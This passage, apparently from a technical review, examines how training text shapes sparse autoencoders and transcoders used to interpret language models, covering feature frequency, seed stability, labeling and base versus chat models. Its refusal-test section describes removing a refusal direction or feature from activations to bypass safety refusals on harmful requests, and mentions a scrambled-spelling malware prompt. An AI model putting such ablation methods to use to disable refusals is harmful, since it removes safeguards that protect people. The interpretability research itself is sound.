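The formula assumes that training can find the feature, which requires enough examples. In the data that Draye and colleagues used to train their Llama CLT, a pattern that occurs on one token in 10 million appears only about 30 times. Each row of the CLT's encoder has 2,048 weights, so a feature trained on 30 examples could easily come to respond to something they share by accident.

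A rare feature has to be very selective as well. With $g = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, each correct activation lowers the loss by 4 and each false one raises it by at least 1, so a feature with more than four false activations for every correct one raises the loss overall. If its pattern occurs on one token in a thousand, the feature can have up to four false activations per thousand tokens, but if the pattern occurs on one token in 10 million, it can have only four per 10 million.

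Training on ten times as many tokens gives the transcoder ten times as many examples of every pattern but doesn't change $p$, so in the example above it would still learn the date split instead of the function feature. A wider transcoder has room for both but gets no additional examples of either.

Changing the mix helps with both problems. If code goes from 1% to 10% of a corpus of the same size, code features become ten times as valuable and have ten times as many examples. A researcher who has no more code can instead multiply the loss on code tokens by ten, which raises the value of code features by the same factor but adds no examples.

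### Patterns that always appear together

The mix also determines which features a transcoder can tell apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together in the activation data, training an SAE to reconstruct the data can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

If Python is the only programming language in a corpus, a feature for code and a feature for Python would always be active together. If their strengths are also in constant proportion, one merged feature can replace both and reduce the sparsity penalty on every code token, so training favours it. If JavaScript is added to the corpus, the merged feature would make the wrong prediction on some of the code, which pushes training towards separate features.

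The same argument applies to transcoders. In addition, a transcoder gains nothing by separating code from Python at a layer whose output doesn't depend on the difference, even if the corpus contains both languages.

This is a problem for anyone studying concepts across languages. In an English-only corpus, a feature for an idea and a feature for its English expression are active on the same tokens. A researcher can test whether the trained feature responds to French text, but training did not favor either result.

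### How well the account fits SAEs

Some of the first large-scale evidence came from SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The less often a concept occurred, the larger an SAE generally had to be to contain a feature for it. Claude could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

The formula predicts this, but frequency may affect $g$ as well as $p$, because a language model also learns more from concepts that appear often and may represent them more strongly. The missing boroughs could be rare in the SAE's training text, weak in the activations at that point in the model, or both. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to keep the language model fixed and change how often the boroughs appear in the SAE's training text.

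Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. As the number of features grew from 16,384 to 524,288, most features were active on a smaller share of tokens, although a group of very frequent ones remained. Some of this shift was inevitable, because at an L0 of about 50 the average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens in the narrowest SAE and 0.01% in the widest. The comparison doesn't show how many of the rarer features represent new concepts and how many are finer splits of old ones.

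Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs on parts of The Pile, and the results only partly fit a simple rule that SAEs do best on common text. The poor results on the multilingual Europarl fit the rule, but the SAEs did best on DeepMind Mathematics, which was probably not a large part of the training text. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the problems were easy because they are formulaic.

That explanation fits the formula if we count the features needed for each kind of text. When a few patterns cover most of a text, a few features are enough to imitate the model on it. Parliamentary speeches in many languages require far more features, each active on a small share of tokens. So we can't predict the error well from a text's share of the corpus unless we also know how varied the text is. This should hold for transcoders too, though the ranking could differ between layers, because some MLP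 layers may do very little on mathematics or on a particular language.

### Training for a single domain

A researcher who only wants to study legal reasoning could train a transcoder on legal text alone. If legal text makes up 0.5% of a general corpus, and a particular legal concept appears on one legal token in 50,000, then the concept appears on one token in 10 million overall. Finding about 800 examples would take 8 billion tokens of general text, but only 40 million tokens of legal text. Training on legal text alone also makes the concept's feature 200 times as valuable, and features for recipes or football no longer compete with it.

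A transcoder trained only on legal text will probably not learn a feature for legal text in general. That feature would be active on every token and incur a penalty each time. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the transcoder adds to every prediction, can supply the same vector without a penalty. Whatever the MLP layer does on all legal text therefore ends up in the bias rather than in a feature, even though it may be what the researcher wants to find. The transcoder will also add that vector to its predictions for non-legal text.

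A mixed corpus avoids most of this. Raising legal text from 0.5% to 20% makes legal features 40 times as valuable but reduces the value of features for other text by only a fifth. At 8 billion tokens, the concept would have about 32,000 examples. But the researcher would need 1.6 billion tokens of legal text.

With a mixed corpus, the researcher can also check what the transcoder has lost by measuring its error separately on legal and general text and comparing both with the errors of a transcoder trained on the original mix. If the error on general text is barely higher, the extra legal text has done little harm.

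### Separating the model, the transcoder and the label

Two sets of features can seem to differ for several reasons, and each needs its own experiment to test. Training on different text may have changed what the language model computes. The transcoder may have been unable to represent something the language model does. Or the features may be the same but labeled differently because researchers looked at different examples.

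| Claim | Change | Keep the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text changed what the model computes | The language model's training text | The transcoder's training text and the text used for labels |
| The text changed what the transcoder can represent | The transcoder's training text | The language model and the text used for labels |
| The text changed the labels | The text used for labels | The language model and the transcoder |

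In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained four 12-layer, GPT-2-style language models on text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They trained a fifth model on text with no English.

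They then trained a CLT for each model on about 200 million tokens, but sampled the activations equally from all the languages. The percentages therefore describe the training text of the language models, not that of the CLTs.

To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues counted the sequences in each language on which it was active and converted the counts to shares $p_l$. They scored the feature by the entropy of those shares. Dividing by the highest possible value gives

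$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l.$$

A feature that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, and a feature that is active in only one scores 0.

The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern was similar in all four mixes, and the model without English had it too, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A CLT for Llama-3.2-1B also showed the pattern, but CLTs for small four-layer models didn't. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that a space shared between languages forms in the middle layers whether or not English dominates. Because they kept the CLTs' mix the same, the stability of the pattern is evidence about the language models. However, the CLTs processed only 16 tokens at a time, so the result doesn't cover features that depend on more distant text.

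If the CLT's own training text were 90% English, French would fall from 20% of the tokens to 2.5%. According to the formula, features active only in French would then be worth an eighth as much and have an eighth as many examples, while features active only in English would become 4.5 times as valuable. Features equally active in all the languages would keep their value. Such a CLT would probably describe English in more detail and miss many patterns specific to French, even for a language model that handles both equally well. Harrasse and colleagues sensibly sampled the languages equally to avoid this kind of bias, but they didn't train an unbalanced CLT to measure how large the bias is.

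One of their case studies gives more direct evidence that training text changes what a model computes. The researchers asked the models for the opposite of "men" in each language. In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features related to men and women was active for most languages but not for Arabic. In the models trained on 50% English or less, it was active for Arabic too. When the researchers added the missing features' contribution to the model's activations, the model gave the right answer in Arabic. Since the CLT contained the features and they worked when activated, they were most likely missing because the language model failed to activate them. But the case study tested only one prompt, and the researchers grouped the features by hand.

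Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on Arabic, Chinese or German, and then fine-tuned the original CLT on the new model's activations. The CLT's features changed most in the later layers. Some of that change could come from the CLT's further training, or from a different mix of text if the researchers changed it, rather than from the new language model. Fine-tuning the original CLT on the same text with the original language model's activations would show how much of the change came from the extra training and the text.

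The paper's figures for the overlap between languages are also doubtful. It reports that 77% of the language-specific features of the non-English languages were also English-specific in the model trained on 20% English text, rising to 84% in the model trained on 90%. By the paper's definition, at least half of the sequences that activate a language-specific feature must be in that language. A feature can therefore be specific to two languages only if its sequences are split exactly evenly between them, so the overlap should be close to zero. The calculation may have used a different definition from the one in the paper. Until that is clear, the figures can't support the claim that more English training text pulls the other languages towards English.

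### How much two runs on the same text disagree

Retraining on the same text also changes the features, so any claim about the effect of a corpus needs a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and on two datasets. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

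Transcoders have the same problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using pairs of TopK transcoders with 64 active features per token. Each transcoder was trained on about 490 million tokens, and those in a pair differed only in their seed. A feature counted as shared if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

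| Number of features | Shared features | Share of all features | Share of activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,536 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 131,072 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

The widest transcoder had 32 times as many features as the narrowest but only 2.2 times as many shared ones. Its shared features were active about 6.5 times as often as its average feature. This fits the idea that frequent patterns are learned most reliably, but the widest transcoder also had only about 470 training tokens per feature, compared with 15,000 for the narrowest. Longer training made Yeung's SAEs agree more, so a longer run might also produce more than 22,000 shared features.

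About half of those 22,000 features closely matched a single neuron in the MLP layer, and the paper calls these neuron features. In the narrowest transcoder, they made up more than three-quarters of the shared features. Neurons are part of the language model's fixed weights, so neuron features may depend less on the transcoder's corpus than other features do. If so, someone comparing transcoders trained on two corpora could find the same neuron features in both and miss large differences among the other features.

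Some of the disagreement may come from the random starting weights rather than from what the transcoders learned. In TopK transcoders with 262,144 features, the encoder weights of the other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting values. If two such features learned exactly the same thing from unrelated starting points, their cosine similarity would be about $1 - 0.48^2 = 0.77$, only just above the threshold. Features that stayed closer to their starting weights could fail to match even if training had moved them in the same direction.

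JumpReLU transcoders were more stable across seeds. With 262,144 features, about 67,000 recurred in the other seed, compared with 28,000 for TopK transcoders trained with the same code. Comparing corpora should therefore be more informative with JumpReLU, because it has more stable features that a change of text could remove.

For a fair comparison, a researcher could train three transcoders from the same starting weights and on the same number of tokens, two on separate samples of one corpus and the third on a different mix. The overlap between the first two shows how much the features change when only the particular texts change. If the third overlaps less with them, the mix is the likely cause. Features that stay near their starting weights would match automatically, so the researcher should leave them out. The researcher should also report neuron features separately and repeat the test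 with several seeds.

Researchers can also look for particular concepts instead of matching whole sets of features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does this for 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", each appearing at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text. For each phrase, the researchers picked the feature that best detected it and checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated that feature most strongly. For a public Gemma 3 4B transcoder, it did for 75.6% of the phrases.

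On Qwen 3 4B, a plain TopK transcoder succeeded for 2.6% of the phrases. Another transcoder, trained on the same dataset with a Matryoshka objective, which also trains smaller subsets of the features to work on their own, succeeded for 21.7%. Because the training method alone made an eightfold difference, comparing public transcoders that differ in both method and text can't isolate the effect of the text.

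Finding a phrase feature doesn't prove that the MLP layer has a separate step for the phrase either. The same paper compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the real layer and of a transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while the remaining features scored about 0.05. A transcoder can learn a feature for a frequent phrase because the feature helps predict the output, even if the layer computes that output differently. The test covered only small changes to the input, so the remaining features could still help describe the effects of larger ones.

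### The text behind a label

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, so a different set of texts can lead to a different label for the same feature in the same transcoder.

A feature's multilingual score depends on the mix of languages in the sample. A feature that is active on the same proportion of sequences in all five languages scores 1 on a balanced sample, but only 0.29 on a sample with 90% English and 2.5% of each other language. In the second sample, nine out of ten examples that a researcher sees are in English, so the researcher might well label it an English feature. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by using a balanced sample.

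Scores based on the 100 sequences that activated each feature most strongly were consistently lower than scores based on a broad sample, so features looked more specific to one language when judged only by their strongest examples. The gap was largest in the earliest layers, where many features respond mainly to a single token but are also active on a few unrelated ones.

Rare features may not get a usable label. Draye and colleagues give 10 million tokens as an example of how much text their labelling tool might scan. A feature active on one token in 10 million would appear in that text only once on average, and might not appear at all. It could look dead or meaningless even if the transcoder learned it from 800 examples. If the researcher has some idea which domain is relevant, scanning extra text from that domain would fix this without retraining.

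## Base-model text or the model's own conversations

Developers usually train a chat assistant in two stages. Pretraining on web pages, books and code produces a base model. Further training on conversations and similar data, called fine-tuning, turns it into a chat model that answers requests. A researcher who wants transcoders for the chat model has to choose which model to record activations from, which text to record them on, and whether to start the transcoders from random weights or from those of a transcoder for the base model.

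Conversations differ from web pages in format as well as content. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends, and the model writes part of the text itself. Researchers call a model-generated reply a rollout.

### Four recipes

Four projects recorded activations from a chat model but used very different text.

| Project | Text | Replies in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B's chat version | Pretraining documents between chat markers | None |
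| Gemma Scope 2, chat versions of Gemma 3 | Public prompts with generated replies | The model's own |
| CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Pretraining and fine-tuning data, proportions not given | Probably some |
| Transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Web text | None |

Lieberum and colleagues put each pretraining document in a user's turn and added the markers that prompt the model to reply. The text stopped there, so the SAEs trained on the markers but not on any replies.

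McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma model write its own replies. LMSYS-Chat-1M already contains replies, but they come from various other models. Generating new replies takes more compute but gives text that the model itself would write.

They also started from the SAEs and transcoders for the base models and continued training on the conversations. They say this speeds up training, keeps sparsity stable and lets them compare the base and chat versions directly. It also helps with the shortage of data, since all the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M total only about 100 million tokens. However, a new chat concept may not get a feature if no existing feature is close to it.

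### How well SAEs transfer to chat models

Reusing base-model SAEs would avoid most of this work, and early tests were encouraging. In one test, researchers used text from The Pile to train one SAE on the middle-layer residual stream of Mistral 7B and another on that of its chat version, then inserted each SAE into the chat model.

| Test text | SAE trained on | L0 | Increase in loss | FVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
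| The Pile | Chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| The Pile | Base model | 126 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Chat model's replies | Chat model | 168 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Chat model's replies | Base model | 190 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The base SAE did almost as well on loss, though it used more features. Both SAEs had a much higher FVU on replies than on The Pile, and this gap was larger than the gap between the two SAEs.

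These figures leave out the less than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. With those tokens included, its FVU on The Pile was 0.68. Training it on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations reduced that to 0.35, close to the 0.31 of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The extra text also came from The Pile, so the result shows that an SAE can adapt to a new model with little extra training, but it doesn't test whether an SAE can adapt to conversations.

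Transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights changed more than usual during fine-tuning, so researchers should test transfer on each pair of models before relying on it.

Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than those trained on the chat model, but the gap in FVU was larger. On users' prompts, inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss. They explain that fine-tuning trains a model to write replies rather than predict what users will say, so the loss on prompts is a poor test.

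The comparison mainly shows the effect of changing the model. The base and chat SAEs were trained on the same pretraining documents, with markers added for the chat SAEs, so neither kind was trained on replies.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the effects of text and model separately. They trained SAEs on web text for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching the test text from web pages to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model then added another 2–3%. They seem to mean percentage points, since they add the two figures. The change of text accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

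SAEs trained on the chat models and conversations did better still, with a gap of about 9%, despite using a quarter as many training tokens. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with little change in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

### How loss and FVU can disagree

FVU ignores the direction of an error, but the loss doesn't. For replies that the model samples from its own probabilities, as in the Gemma test, we can write this down. If $p$ is the model's next-token distribution and $\hat{p}$ is the distribution with the SAE inserted, the expected increase in loss is

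$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim p}\bigl[\log p(t) - \log \hat{p}(t)\bigr] = \text{KL}(p, \hat{p}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top F e.$$

Here $e$ is the SAE's reconstruction error, and the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the prediction is to small errors in each direction. FVU depends only on $e^\top e$.

Suppose a chat SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and raises the loss by 0.100. A base SAE makes the same errors and also misses some chat features that account for another 5% of the variance, so its FVU is 0.25, which is 25% higher. If errors in those directions affect the prediction a tenth as much per unit of variance, the base SAE raises the loss by 0.1025, only 2.5% more than the chat SAE.

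Lieberum and colleagues offer one such explanation, speculating that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features and also adds some chat features that have little effect on the next token.

Part of the disagreement may come from scale. In the Mistral test on replies, the base SAE's increase in loss and its FVU were both 10% larger than the chat SAE's. On The Pile, the two SAEs differed by about 25% in loss increase and 27% in FVU. The relative differences are similar on both measures, but the gap in loss looks tiny because both increases are small compared with the increase from removing the layer's activations altogether.

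The average loss can also hide a missing rare feature, just as a flat training curve can. Suppose 1% of replies are refusals, and that missing one feature raises the loss by 3 on the first token of each refusal. With 300-token replies, the average loss rises by only

$$\frac{0.01 \times 3}{300} = 0.0001.$$

Anyone studying refusals would still care about that feature.

### The refusal test

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested for one such concept, the "refusal direction" that earlier work had found in chat models. Removing this direction from the activations stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. An SAE that describes the model well should be able to express the direction with a few relevant features.

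They trained two SAEs on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small Alibaba model. Both had 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens from the middle-layer residual stream. One used The Pile, with each document in a user's turn as in Gemma Scope, and the other used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The test works as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests, including the closing markers.
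2. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful average to get the refusal direction $r$.
3. Pass the same activations through the SAE and subtract the averages of its reconstructions to get $\hat{r}$.
4. Compare $\hat{r}$ with $r$.

The decoder bias cancels in the subtraction, so

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i,$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. The features with the largest differences contribute most to the reconstructed direction.

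The conversation SAE reproduced the direction much more accurately. The researchers also took each SAE's top features and refitted their weights to match $r$ as closely as possible. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to match $r$ better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did.

The conversation SAE's top features were also easier to interpret. Two were active on the markers after harmful requests, and a third on the markers after harmless ones. The Pile SAE's top three included one often active at the end of the assistant's replies and another active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

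Finally, Kissane and colleagues found the feature in each SAE that pointed closest to the refusal direction, and removed its decoder direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. On 100 harmful requests, removing the conversation SAE's feature bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the Pile SAE's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

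Standard measures showed a much less dramatic difference between the SAEs.

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Increase in loss | FVU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 0.19 |
| The Pile | Conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 0.25 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 0.19 |
| Conversations | The Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 0.26 |

The Pile SAE raised the loss on conversations 1.3 times as much as the conversation SAE did, but the conversation SAE raised the loss on The Pile 2.2 times as much as the Pile SAE did. Training only on conversations therefore has a considerable drawback for anyone who also wants to study ordinary text.

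Kissane and colleagues then repeated the training on the base model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for The Pile, so the text mattered more than the model for this concept. Their explanation is that harmful requests are so rare in The Pile that few or no features specialise in them (the frequency effect from the previous section).

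This resolves most of the apparent conflict with the transfer results. An SAE can transfer well between models when the text stays the same and still lack features that appear only with different text. However, the study covers one small model with one SAE per setting, and SAEs can differ considerably between random seeds. The gap in the refusal test is probably too large for seed variation alone to explain, but the exact numbers may not generalise.

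Galichin and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B suggest that an SAE trained on web text can still capture some of what drives refusal. They took an SAE trained on the base model's activations on web text and selected the 64 features whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. A combination of those features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Removing the combined direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to about 10%.

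When Galichin and colleagues instead chose the features by their activity in the base model, the similarity was 0.34 and about 70% of responses stayed safe. Only five features were in both sets of 64. The team concludes that fine-tuning makes existing features active in new situations. Labels from the base model could therefore mislead someone studying the chat model, even when the SAE transfers well.

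Both studies find that an SAE trained on web text may be able to reconstruct the refusal direction, but it spreads the direction over dozens of features. This makes the model's refusals harder to trace than if the SAE used only one or two.

### Choosing data for a chat transcoder

All these tests used SAEs, and transferring a transcoder involves an additional difficulty. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights of the MLP layer, and with them the function that the transcoder has to imitate. A perfect transcoder for the base model would still have an error on the chat model of

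$$\text{FVU}_{\min} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) - \bar{y}\|_2^2},$$

where $x$ is the chat model's MLP input and $\bar{y}$ is its mean MLP output. A researcher can measure this without training anything, by passing the same inputs through both layers. A result of 0.01 would matter little next to a typical FVU of 0.25, while 0.2 would be a strong reason to continue training on the chat model.

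The effect of the text should carry over to transcoders for layers that help produce refusals, since their features are limited in the same way. The refusal test's target should change to the difference in average MLP output between harmful and harmless requests, because a transcoder doesn't reconstruct the residual stream. In a skip transcoder, the linear path could reproduce much of that difference without any refusal feature, so the test should report the features' contribution separately.

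A sensible recipe is to start from a base-model transcoder and continue training on a mix of web text and the chat model's own replies. The web text keeps features for ordinary documents useful, and the replies cover situations that web pages don't. If generating replies takes too much compute, prompts alone can help. Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on only the 100 million tokens of LMSYS prompts, and it also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did.

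Dropping the activations of the fixed opening chat markers makes sense, as in Gemma Scope, but the pipeline should keep those of the markers after the request. The clearest refusal features were active on these later markers, so a filter that drops every special token would remove the activations needed to learn those features.

### When transcoders read each other's output

Even with perfectly chosen text, a transcoder's inputs in use can differ from its training inputs. During training, every transcoder receives inputs from the original model. To study the whole model, researchers often build a replacement model, in which transcoders replace all the MLP layers. An error at layer 3 then changes the residual stream, so the transcoder at layer 4 receives a slightly different input than it would in the original model. Its own error adds to the change, and errors continue to accumulate through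 the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues call these inputs "off-distribution".

Let $x$ be a layer's original input and $x'$ its input in the replacement model, and let $T$ be a per-layer transcoder. The total error in the layer's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) - T(x') = \underbrace{\text{MLP}(x) - \text{MLP}(x')}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{\text{MLP}(x') - T(x')}_{\text{the transcoder's own}}.$$

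The first part would remain even if this transcoder were perfect, because the input has already changed. The second part is the transcoder's error in imitating the layer on a kind of input it wasn't trained on. If this error is much larger than the ordinary error $\text{MLP}(x) - T(x)$, the mismatch in training data is making the transcoder substantially less accurate.

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced the MLP layers, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The prompts resembled pretraining text, so the results don't show how well the method works on conversations.

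They also changed activations slightly in both models and compared the effects. They used a version of the replacement model that adds back the CLT's original errors, so the two models agree exactly before the change. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error after one layer, but their errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

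This error-corrected version, the local replacement model, is also Ameisen and colleagues' main workaround. It adds each layer's missing output back as a constant and keeps the original attention patterns and normalisation factors, so every feature receives its original input. The correction works for only one prompt at a time, and the computation behind the constants remains unexplained. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, errors accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They note that such prompts are far from typical text, which suggests that adding unusual requests to the training data might help.

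CLTs match the original model's predictions more often than per-layer transcoders do, and larger CLTs match them more often than smaller ones. End-to-end fine-tuning with all the transcoders in place deals with the mismatch more directly, because each transcoder trains on inputs that the others have altered. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, though, this fine-tuning made the computation slightly harder to trace.

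Another possible remedy is to keep the usual reconstruction loss but change the training data. A researcher could run the model with transcoders in the earlier layers, record the altered inputs $x'$, and add them to the training set with $\text{MLP}(x')$ as the target. These activations go out of date as the transcoders change, so the pipeline would have to stream them or rebuild the cache periodically.

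For circuit analysis, $\text{MLP}(x')$ is a better target than the original output $\text{MLP}(x)$. Transcoders trained on $\text{MLP}(x)$ might match the model's predictions more closely, since each would learn to correct earlier transcoder errors. But the real MLP layer doesn't correct those errors, so some features might then describe a computation that the language model never performs.
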